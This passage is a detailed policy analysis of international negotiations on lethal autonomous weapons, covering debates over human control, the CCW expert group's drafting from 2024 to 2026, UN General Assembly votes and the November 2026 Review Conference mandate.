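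Operators can also be too confident in their own judgement. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Operators need to know when to override a machine and when not to, and training that simply encouraged them to disagree more often would prevent some accidents but cause others.

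Israel prefers limits that people set before launch, which do not depend on a communications link or an alert operator. If a munition may search only two kilometres of road for 20 minutes, those limits still hold when the enemy jams its communications. The Tornado case supports Israel's approach. The army had programmed Patriot to recognise anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq actually had. The Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. Either measure might have saved the Tornado without requiring the Patriot crew to do more in the one minute they had.

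But limits reflect only what planners knew when they set them. Patriot's settings treated the lack of an electronic reply as one sign of an enemy, and a fault on board the Tornado kept it from replying. Limits also stay the same if refugees arrive on a road during a weapon's search, though this is less likely when the search is shorter.

In May 2025 the chair of the Geneva expert group asked whether direct control was necessary or whether indirect control, including control before a weapon selects its target, could be enough. Human Rights Watch answered that "absolute human control is not required". It added that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time an operator has to use it, and that the value of pre-set limits depends on their quality and how far ahead people set them. In its view, people should exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before, because that is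 when they have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

This rules out Israel's approach for a six-hour search of a public road, but perhaps not for an attack that begins a minute after someone sets the limits. Human Rights Watch did not say how long is too long. It objected to Britain's policy of basing the amount of control people need on the setting, and preferred to start from the control people actually have and then ask where the weapon may be used. It recalled that supporters of cluster munitions used to say armies could safely fire them at tanks in a desert, and that armies then fired them into towns.

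### When waiting for a person is more dangerous

The strongest case for letting a machine fire without waiting for a person is defence against many missiles at once. In a hypothetical example, a ship facing 20 missiles, with a 5-second check required for each, would check five before the rest arrived. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that defending against such an attack requires a high degree of automation, and warns that operators who distrust the system and interfere too much can also cause disaster.

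The American response to the 2003 shootings shows that too much human control can also make a weapon ineffective. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone could obtain that permission, so Hawley considers that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for it to intercept.

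An army or navy can keep some human control over automatic fire by choosing when to use it. The captain of a warship in open water can switch to it for the few minutes of an attack and switch back afterwards, so a person still makes a decision shortly before the weapon fires, even though nobody approves each shot. Automatic fire was much riskier for the Patriot batteries in Iraq because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

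Some campaigners for a treaty accept such defences. Later in the Lords hearing, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International withdrew the remark about banning Phalanx if it targeted people, saying, "I misspoke." Coyle said the gun should come under a treaty's rules on human control rather than its prohibitions, because it operates within a defined time and space, its crew can switch it on and off, and it does not learn.

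## How the positions changed the Geneva draft text, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026 the expert group in Geneva tried to write a text on autonomous weapons that all 128 parties to the convention could accept. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed a draft in August 2024 and kept revising it, and delegates called it the rolling text. According to Digital Watch, a version from November 2024 covered how to characterise the weapons and how international humanitarian law applies to them, and treated human control and judgement as essential. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further versions from March and May 2025. Another followed in December, and the version of 5 June 2026 became the core of the draft report. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

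A government's preferred wording may appear in a draft text without that government having influenced it, because several delegations often ask for the same thing and the chair may have had other reasons for including it. The best evidence of influence is a request followed by a matching change, particularly if few other delegations made the same request.

### "Identify", "lethal" and the missing human

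The rolling text begins by describing the weapons it covers. Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025) quotes the May 2025 wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains the December wording, and Sari (2026) quotes the wording that went into the draft report.

| Version | What the weapon can do | Whose intervention is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
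| May 2025 | "select and engage a target" | "a human user in the execution of these tasks" |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" |
| June 2026 | "identify, select, and engage a target" | "a human operating the system" |

Israel, South Korea and Singapore asked for the word "identify" at an online consultation on 28 May 2025, and the United States argued for it too. The American delegation said that a weapon cannot select a target without identifying it, whereas a simple mine explodes on contact. The word would therefore exclude such mines, which have their own rules. Austria objected that it would also exclude most loitering munitions. Of the five examples of these that In den Bosch had given in a background paper for the consultation, Austria thought only one would still count as autonomous. The ICRC feared that the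 group would exempt the crudest weapons, which are probably the most indiscriminate.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in December the chair restored "identify" and added a sub-paragraph to reassure the word's opponents. A weapon would still count if "a human operator sets the parameters of the target(s)". The radar-hunting munition therefore qualifies, although people wrote the description of the radars it looks for. The four states probably influenced the change, since it followed the request. But an earlier version had also contained the word, and the Americans said the group had agreed on it in 2019, so the chair may partly have been returning to earlier wording.

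In den Bosch also removed a definition of "lethal" from the December draft, but kept a statement that a weapon still counts if a force uses it only to damage objects or injure people. A United Nations transcript shows that several states tried to bring lethality back when the last session opened on 31 August 2026. Russia wanted to add "causing death to a person". China wanted the text to say that the weapons are "designed to be used to kill people" and can do so. Israel, India and the United States preferred "with lethal force", and Israel and India also wanted to replace "can" with "designed to".

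Norway raised good objections to the first two proposals. Under Russia's wording, it might be impossible to know whether a weapon belonged to the category until it had been fired and someone had died. The problem with China's wording was that manufacturers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, not specifically to kill, and their intentions are hard to prove. The maker of Harpy could say that it designed the munition to destroy radars.

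In den Bosch put "with lethal force" into a new proposal that day but left out "can", which Britain asked him to restore. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Germany, Norway, Canada, Japan and Belgium supported Britain's request, while Israel preferred the wording without "can". Switzerland suggested writing only "with force", which Canada and several European countries found easier to accept.

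On 4 September, before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair put on record how delegates had understood it. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, "including the manner of engagement". A weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none. The remark about the manner of engagement suggests that some reference to force remained, but that it described what the weapon can do rather than what happens to the target.

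On that reading, Phalanx in automatic mode qualifies even when it fires at a missile. The House of Lords committee's definition, which the Geneva wording otherwise closely resembles, had left this unclear. Nothing indicates that delegates took the wording from the Lords. The British government rejected the committee's definition in 2024, partly because it depended on a weapon's capability, but two and a half years later British diplomats in Geneva argued for a test based on what a weapon can do. The evidence that Britain influenced the text is fairly strong, because other delegations credited the proposal to Britain and the final wording has the same meaning.

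Israel had more success with another part of the description. The draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, and Israel worried that this would cover outside information sources that a weapon relies on but that are not part of it. Russia, by contrast, wanted to be sure that a system would still count if its targeting, command and attack elements were in separate units. The chair changed the phrase to components that "operate together", which Israel called a positive step. The new phrase could still cover targeting software on one machine and a warhead on another, provided that no person intervenes between them.

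### Which human decisions take a weapon out of the category

In 2026 the chair added a sentence that excludes a weapon from the category of autonomous weapons when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine its specific target or group of targets. Pakistan saw a danger in the word "group". Armies usually define groups of targets by their characteristics, so a munition sent to find any tank in a wide area might fall outside the category, although such weapons were the reason for the talks. To prevent this, the ICRC proposed the wording "group of specific targets", and Austria, Norway and Switzerland agreed.

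In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets" but addressed Pakistan's objection in his statement of 4 September. He said the phrase means a group the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members to attack, the weapon stays in the category. Norway had given a similar example of such a group, a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road.

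The Pentagon has almost the same exception for a "specific target group", and it too covers a formation of tanks. Yet the American delegation had called the word "specific" redundant and accepted it only to help reach consensus. The resemblance may come from earlier American contributions, but that week's debate does not show this.

Brazil pointed out that a munition sent against one specific target may search for it for hours or even days, and that the circumstances may have changed completely by the time it attacks. It wanted to exclude a weapon from the category only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. The chair tried the words "and the moment of engagement". Israel objected that the person had already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China objected because it did not want to bring passively activated weapons into the category.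 It said that such weapons have existed since the First World War and that their operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. Singapore observed that people can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but cannot determine them. In his statement on 4 September the chair explained the exclusion only by who had determined the targets, and did not mention how long a weapon may search for them.

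### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgment"

The December 2025 draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Ireland, Britain and the ICRC had supported the phrase at the May 2025 consultation, although Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". "Meaningful" implies that some control is too weak to count, while "context-appropriate" implies only that the amount needed varies.

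Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. Israel regards control as a means of obeying the law, and Russia called the term subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. The United States said that states already understood such terms differently, and that joining judgement and control "in a single package" would leave even more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to set out the existing rules of IHL in detail and specific measures for carrying them out. South Korea shared the concern about differing interpretations and suggested a footnote or a one-page explanation.

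The phrase settles little by itself, as the Americans argued, but the group Article 36 replied that it was shorthand and that more specific rules in the draft gave it content. The December version does contain such rules. It says states should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations, and should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. States should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

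The phrase resembles Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", which the ministry adopted in 2022. British diplomats defended it in May 2025, arguing that people can control a weapon's effects only if they take the context into account. They conceded to the Americans that IHL does not require human control as such. Britain is therefore an obvious candidate for the source of the phrase, but the idea that control should vary with the context was common by then, and Brazil defended it just as strongly.

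Eleven European states, including France, Germany, Norway and the Netherlands, submitted a working paper on the "human element" in 2025, so the Netherlands was trying to shape the wording while also chairing the talks. Some of these states were flexible about when people must exercise control. Germany said this would mostly happen before a weapon selects its target. France also emphasised programming and mission limits, but added that some situations call for more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon when necessary and feasible. By then, Israel was one of several states that thought people could exercise enough control before an attack.

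At the last session delegates were discussing "control and human judgment" instead. In the new order, "human" clearly describes the judgement but not necessarily the control, so an automatic shut-off could count as control. Britain preferred this version because a person exercises judgement, whereas a state puts control measures in place over its systems. The change also met part of the American objection to a single package. After the group adopted the report, the United States praised it for explaining how the two concepts relate, according to a United Nations transcript. Australia, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa had also insisted in 2025 that judgement and control were different.

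The phrase does not include the word "meaningful". UNODA (2026) lists a side event on 1 September with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

On 1 September, Israel proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, an idea Italy later described as part of the result. Israel was supporting wording already under discussion. Turkey had welcomed the same idea in the chair's suggestions a day earlier, and In den Bosch had asked about indirect control in May 2025.

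The evidence is better for the rule on changes to mission parameters, to which Israel had objected. The chair made mostly stylistic changes to this rule in the revised draft of 3 September, and Turkey still referred to it the next day, shortly before the group adopted the report. But a week later, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters among the matters missing from the report. The rule apparently disappeared or was shortened in the last hours, as Israel had wanted, but that does not prove that Israel was responsible. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

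### Banning weapons that cannot obey the law

The December draft prohibited the use of weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL", all of which are already illegal. It did not prohibit a weapon merely because people lacked control over it.

A second prohibition came closer to requiring control. Armies may not use a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances". The hypothetical munition that learns for three days would probably fail this test over inhabited land but might pass it in a closed area of sea. The words "as required by IHL" leave the old disagreement unresolved, because a government that thinks IHL requires only a sensible search area would not have to do anything more.

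Some governments had asked for a wider ban. In 2022 seven European states wanted to outlaw lethal weapons completely outside human control, and in 2024 Britain rejected any without context-appropriate human involvement. The December prohibitions include neither idea and look more like the draft articles that Britain, the United States and nine other states submitted in 2025, whose prohibitions were "on the basis of international humanitarian law". The group's mandate required it to consider such proposals, so they may well have influenced the text. A ban on what is already unlawful is also the easiest kind for 128 states to accept.

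The December draft would prohibit more weapons than the ban China proposes, because a single defect would be enough to prohibit a weapon. It would prohibit an inherently indiscriminate weapon even if the crew could switch it off and the weapon never learned.

The ability to stop a weapon appeared only among the measures that states "should" take. The weapons should be ones that people can deactivate "in a timely manner" "and/or" that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of "and/or", a munition with no data link would meet this provision if it destroyed itself after an hour, although nobody could stop it during that hour. China's condition for an acceptable weapon is much stricter, because people must be able to suspend the weapon at any time.

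Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, had criticised the chair's background paper for treating kill switches as unproblematic, and asked delegates to reconsider how people look for confirmation of what they already believe. Under the December draft, states should also "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but the draft set no minimum time or information for the operator. France did not list deactivation among the matters missing from the final report, so some form of the deactivation clause may have survived.

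The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) called the draft report a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states to keep the characterisation, the prohibitions and the practical measures of control. But it found two larger gaps. The draft had no ban on weapons that target people, and it had lost an earlier restriction on the kinds of object that autonomous weapons may attack. The December wording was "military objects", which the ICRC wanted to replace with "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. This would protect, for example, a bus that had carried soldiers but returned to civilian service before the strike.

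The Holy See and Sri Lanka also asked for a ban on weapons that target people. In den Bosch, the chair, did not mention either of the ICRC's additions when he presented the main changes in the revised draft on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. He did announce that he had removed a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which they considered treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

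Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted this. In January, however, observers on their side of the argument had criticized the paragraph for an exception that let states keep some of the prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair had borrowed the exception from the treaty on cluster munitions.

Without the deleted paragraph, the December prohibitions cover only the use of weapons. China also supported prohibiting only use in 2018. But Turkey is the state on record as objecting to "shall", and the chair's explanation does not link the deletion to China.

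### Bargaining power and China's small part

In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025) calling the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Sharing4Good, *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*). By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Brazil repeated the message on 31 August for 39 parties, which did not include Britain, China or Israel.

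These statements showed how many governments wanted a treaty, but they probably gave those governments less influence over the drafting. A delegation that has declared a text sufficient has little left to bargain with, while one that might still block the report can keep asking for changes. Norway called the June 2026 characterisation "a marked step back" but accepted it. Supporters of a treaty did keep some of what they wanted, most importantly a characterisation based on capability rather than the designer's purpose.

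China, like Israel, could have blocked the report, but it had little visible effect on the text. It submitted no working paper to the group in 2025 or 2026. Varella's account of the May 2025 consultation, which does not cover every speaker, mentions no Chinese intervention. The lack of papers does not by itself show a lack of influence, since Israel submitted none either and several of its requests were still met.

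China's requests were less successful. On 31 August it asked the chair, In den Bosch, to delete the sentence under which a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics. China thought the sentence might cover ordinary missiles. In den Bosch immediately warned against removing parts of the package, and the sentence stayed. The group also did not adopt China's test, which was based on what a weapon is designed to do. China's objection to the phrase "the moment of engagement" had more support, but it was not China's alone, since Israel and Singapore were making similar points.

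China's five characteristics also did not shape the draft's description of the weapons, which a weapon can meet even if it is discriminate, unable to learn and easy to switch off. In the open debates, China mostly asked for changes to other people's wording and did not try to add its own definition to the text. It may have pressed its views harder in the chair's informal consultations with the parties in June and August 2026.

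## The UN votes and the November 2026 decision

The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority, unlike the talks in Geneva, where a single party can block a decision. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but the votes show what positions governments take when none of them has a veto. Austria put forward the first resolution in 2023, and the Assembly has voted on the subject every year since. Each resolution goes first to the First Committee, where all 193 member states deal with disarmament, and then to the plenary, where the same states vote again some weeks later.

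### Four years of votes

No more than five states have ever voted against one of these resolutions in the First Committee.

| First Committee | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
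| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China abstained in October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Britain was not among the opponents. In the plenary, the five governments voted as follows from 2023 to 2025.

| Plenary | For | Against | Abstaining | Israel | China | UK | US | Russia |
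| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained | Abstained | For | For | Against |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained | Abstained | For | For | Against |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | For | Against | Against |

The rise from 152 to 166 votes in favour probably came more from higher turnout than from states changing their positions. The roll-call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 26 member states that did not vote, and the one in its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists nine.

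The resolutions also called for different things. The first invited governments to send their views to the Secretary-General. The second set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that by October 2026 the First Committee was calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". A government could therefore support the first resolution and oppose the last without changing its position, though the American reversal also followed a change of president in January 2025.

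Russia gave its reasons in 2023, telling the First Committee that these weapons can do their tasks more efficiently than human operators because they make errors less likely. It also complained of the draft's "undue focus" on human rights and ethics, according to the verbatim record (United Nations, 2023). Egypt voted in favour, and its delegate said that even an algorithm that could determine what is legal could never determine what is ethical (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the meeting).

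Israel had an obvious objection to the earlier resolutions, because the talks in New York were outside the CCW and it thinks such initiatives duplicate the convention's work. That objection does not explain its vote in October 2026, when the resolution left the matter to the CCW and only called on the parties there to negotiate. China's abstentions fit its view that conditions for a treaty are not yet mature.

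Some of the abstentions may have had more to do with Russia than with the law of war. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the states that abstained in December 2024. None of them had abstained or voted against a year earlier. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and the other five are close to the fighting or to Russian territory. They may have become warier of limits on weapons they could need.

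### The rival mandates

The expert group's mandate ended with its report of September 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide in November what the group should do next. The parties considered three proposals and adopted none unchanged.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft to the parties in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
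| Peru | A protocol | Draft to the parties in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of unspecified legal nature | Report to the parties in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) argued that delegates should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussions. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower version that gave negotiators an extra year but kept the aim of a protocol.

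In a paper dated 4 November, the United States said that states could revise a non-binding text more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The argument about speed is weaker than it looks. The blinding-laser protocol took almost three years to enter into force after states adopted it in 1995. If a protocol adopted in 2028 took as long, it would bind its first members in about 2031, when the American plan would have ended. The argument about revision is stronger, because amending a treaty is slow and many states would have to ratify the changes. But a protocol that limited where and for how long a weapon may search would not need revising whenever engineers improved the software.

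Russia rejected new restrictions. Maria Zakharova, its foreign ministry spokeswoman, called it "premature to argue that the time has supposedly come" for them, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Jurist reports that Russia also argued at the conference that humanitarian law already governs the weapons. This is also Israel's main argument.

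Britain, France and Germany were willing to negotiate but wanted to leave the legal form open. The European Union, which includes France and Germany, took the same position in its statement, backing an "ambitious negotiating mandate" without saying what the negotiations should produce. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes the three governments as more reluctant, saying that they resisted a new law and advocated a non-binding agreement. Yet the same summary counts European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. A government can prefer a non-binding text and still be prepared to accept a treaty if everyone else does, which may fully explain the difference between these accounts. British ministers had little reason to fear public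 opposition if they chose a treaty. In an October poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons.

There is less public evidence on Israel and China, partly because the bargaining took place behind closed doors. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, names Israel with the United States and Russia as arms producers that opposed binding rules, but quotes no Israeli delegate. This is consistent with Israel's vote in October and Kommersant's account of its position. The Guardian listed China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. That seems more supportive than its abstention three weeks earlier, but China has said since 2018 that it wants a treaty of some kind. It may have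 been willing to accept a protocol in November while keeping its narrow definition of what a protocol should ban.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday, 16 November, under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Euronews, as cited by EconoTimes, says Russia objected to the participation of the European Union and civil-society groups. The delegates continued informally and never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

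*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a philanthropic fund, and clearly favours a treaty, but he gives the successive wordings, and the final one matches other reports. A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal at the start of the week. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. Someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

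On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. The presumption was then dropped. At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen had the group "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference ended after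 four.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian distinguished between them, saying Russia was filibustering while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts can be right, because American opposition to a binding commitment helped remove the protocol from the text, and Russia then objected even to a version that left the legal form open. The final document does not list who objected to what.

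### What the parties adopted

Under the previous mandate, which CCW (2025) reproduces, the group had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. It now has to write the instrument, and the conference formally endorsed the elements in the September report as the basis. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems and how states should carry them out. The group will examine how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing.

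Israel could accept almost all of this, since a text that only explained existing law would fit its view that the law is sufficient. States that want to develop the law can cite the reference to developing it. But the group's task is to consider *whether* development is needed, so a delegation that thinks it unnecessary can say so for two more years.

Much of the argument on the last night was about the verb, though it is unclear how much the change matters. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee negotiated one, and the Assembly adopted it in 2024. Delegates who argue over a text line by line until everyone accepts it are negotiating, even if their mandate uses another verb. It matters more that the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the expert group has to write something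 "without prejudging its nature".

This makes drafting harder because a government may accept a sentence in a voluntary guide that it would oppose in a treaty, so a cautious delegation has to treat every sentence as if it might become binding. The dispute over "shall" and "should" had already kept a paragraph out of the September report, and the same problem may recur whenever the group drafts a new paragraph.

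The group will recommend the legal form of the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It works by consensus, so any party could block a protocol by rejecting the text, then the recommendation, or finally the protocol's adoption by the parties in 2028.

The group has ten days of meetings a year. In 2027 it will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September, and its chair will brief the parties in November. Its total of 20 days is fewer than the 25 that the seven states wanted or the 30 in Peru's plan. The conference estimated the cost of ten days at $348,700 and added one full-time post to the convention's small support unit.

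### A step forward or a delay

The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Thöni, who presided, defended the result in the same terms and pointed out that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument, but thought the overwhelming majority in favour of negotiating had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The campaign called the outcome disappointing and a lowest common denominator. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already using the technology and that delay put civilians at risk.

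The Swiss assessment is fair if one compares the new mandate with the old one, because the group must produce an instrument for the first time and has two years instead of three. The new mandate looks worse beside Peru's proposal, because the parties kept the proposal's 2028 deadline but dropped its protocol. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that the military powers had raised many obstacles to a protocol but had not ruled one out, and that the new mandate was at least short. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or did not specify the outcome, because it would be "a meaningless waste of resources". None of the governments that wanted a treaty followed this advice.

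### Why the objectors got more than the majority

The consensus rule gives Austria and Mexico a veto as well as Russia, but a veto is more useful to a government that is content with the existing situation. If the conference had ended without a mandate, Russia would have faced no new restrictions and no further pressure in the expert group, while Austria would have lost the group and three years of drafting. Both sides knew this, so the supporters of a treaty were the ones who kept rewriting their proposal on the last night.

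In the General Assembly, five votes against 163 do not change the outcome. In Geneva, however, a state can veto a text without persuading anyone. Its delegation can say it has no instructions to accept a word and wait until the others remove it. The state does not need many allies, but they help, because a government that blocks a text alone takes all the blame.

The veto is weaker if the majority can credibly move the discussion elsewhere. The United States and Israel want it to stay in the CCW, and a conference that produced nothing would have strengthened the case for moving it. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention. That risk probably helps explain why the opponents accepted a deadline three years earlier than the American one and a text that still mentions a binding protocol.

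### Leaving the CCW

States have moved weapons negotiations out of the CCW before. In 1996, when the CCW tightened its restrictions on mines but did not ban them, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, which they finished in just over a year. At the CCW's Third Review Conference in 2006, Austria noted "with concern" that five years of work had failed to produce a protocol on mines other than anti-personnel mines, according to the CCW summary record. The parties also disagreed about a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway moved the subject outside the convention, and states adopted a treaty banning the weapons in May 2008. The CCW continued to discuss cluster munitions until 2011 without reaching an agreement.

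Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months. They would not need Russia's permission to begin, and they could include the bans on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people, which the ICRC could not get into the September report. Countries outside the CCW could also take part. On the last day in Geneva, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair during a protest over the exclusion of several non-member countries. Egypt has signed the CCW but never ratified it.

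The main argument against leaving is that the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons would stay out of the new treaty. 日本時事新聞 argues from Japan's point of view that if North Korea, Russia, China and the United States did not join, Japan would accept limits that none of its neighbours had to observe. The same worry has already damaged earlier treaties. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) reports, in a paper for its review conference, that the treaty has strengthened the norm against cluster munitions, but that fewer states are joining, one has withdrawn, and others continue to use, transfer and produce them. ThePrint notes that several European countries have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. They include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution of December 2024.

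Staying in the CCW does not solve this problem, because its protocols also bind only the states that join them. In May 2026 the blinding-laser protocol had 111 parties, 17 fewer than the convention itself. Russia could allow the adoption of a protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028 and then not ratify it. The CCW's advantage is that the military powers help to write the text, which makes them more likely to accept it or at least respect parts of it, but also lets them weaken it before it is adopted.

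The resolution that won 163 votes in October 2026 called for negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument", not necessarily a binding one, so a government could vote for it and still refuse to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Britain, France and Germany would be an early test of whether supporters would join such talks, since they wanted to keep the legal form open and would be among the most useful members of a treaty without the United States and Russia.

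Supporters of a treaty could prepare a draft outside the convention while the expert group works until 2028, and use it if the group fails. Opponents might then concede more in Geneva, because the threat to leave would be more believable. But they might also use the draft as an excuse to concede nothing, arguing that the supporters had already decided to leave.
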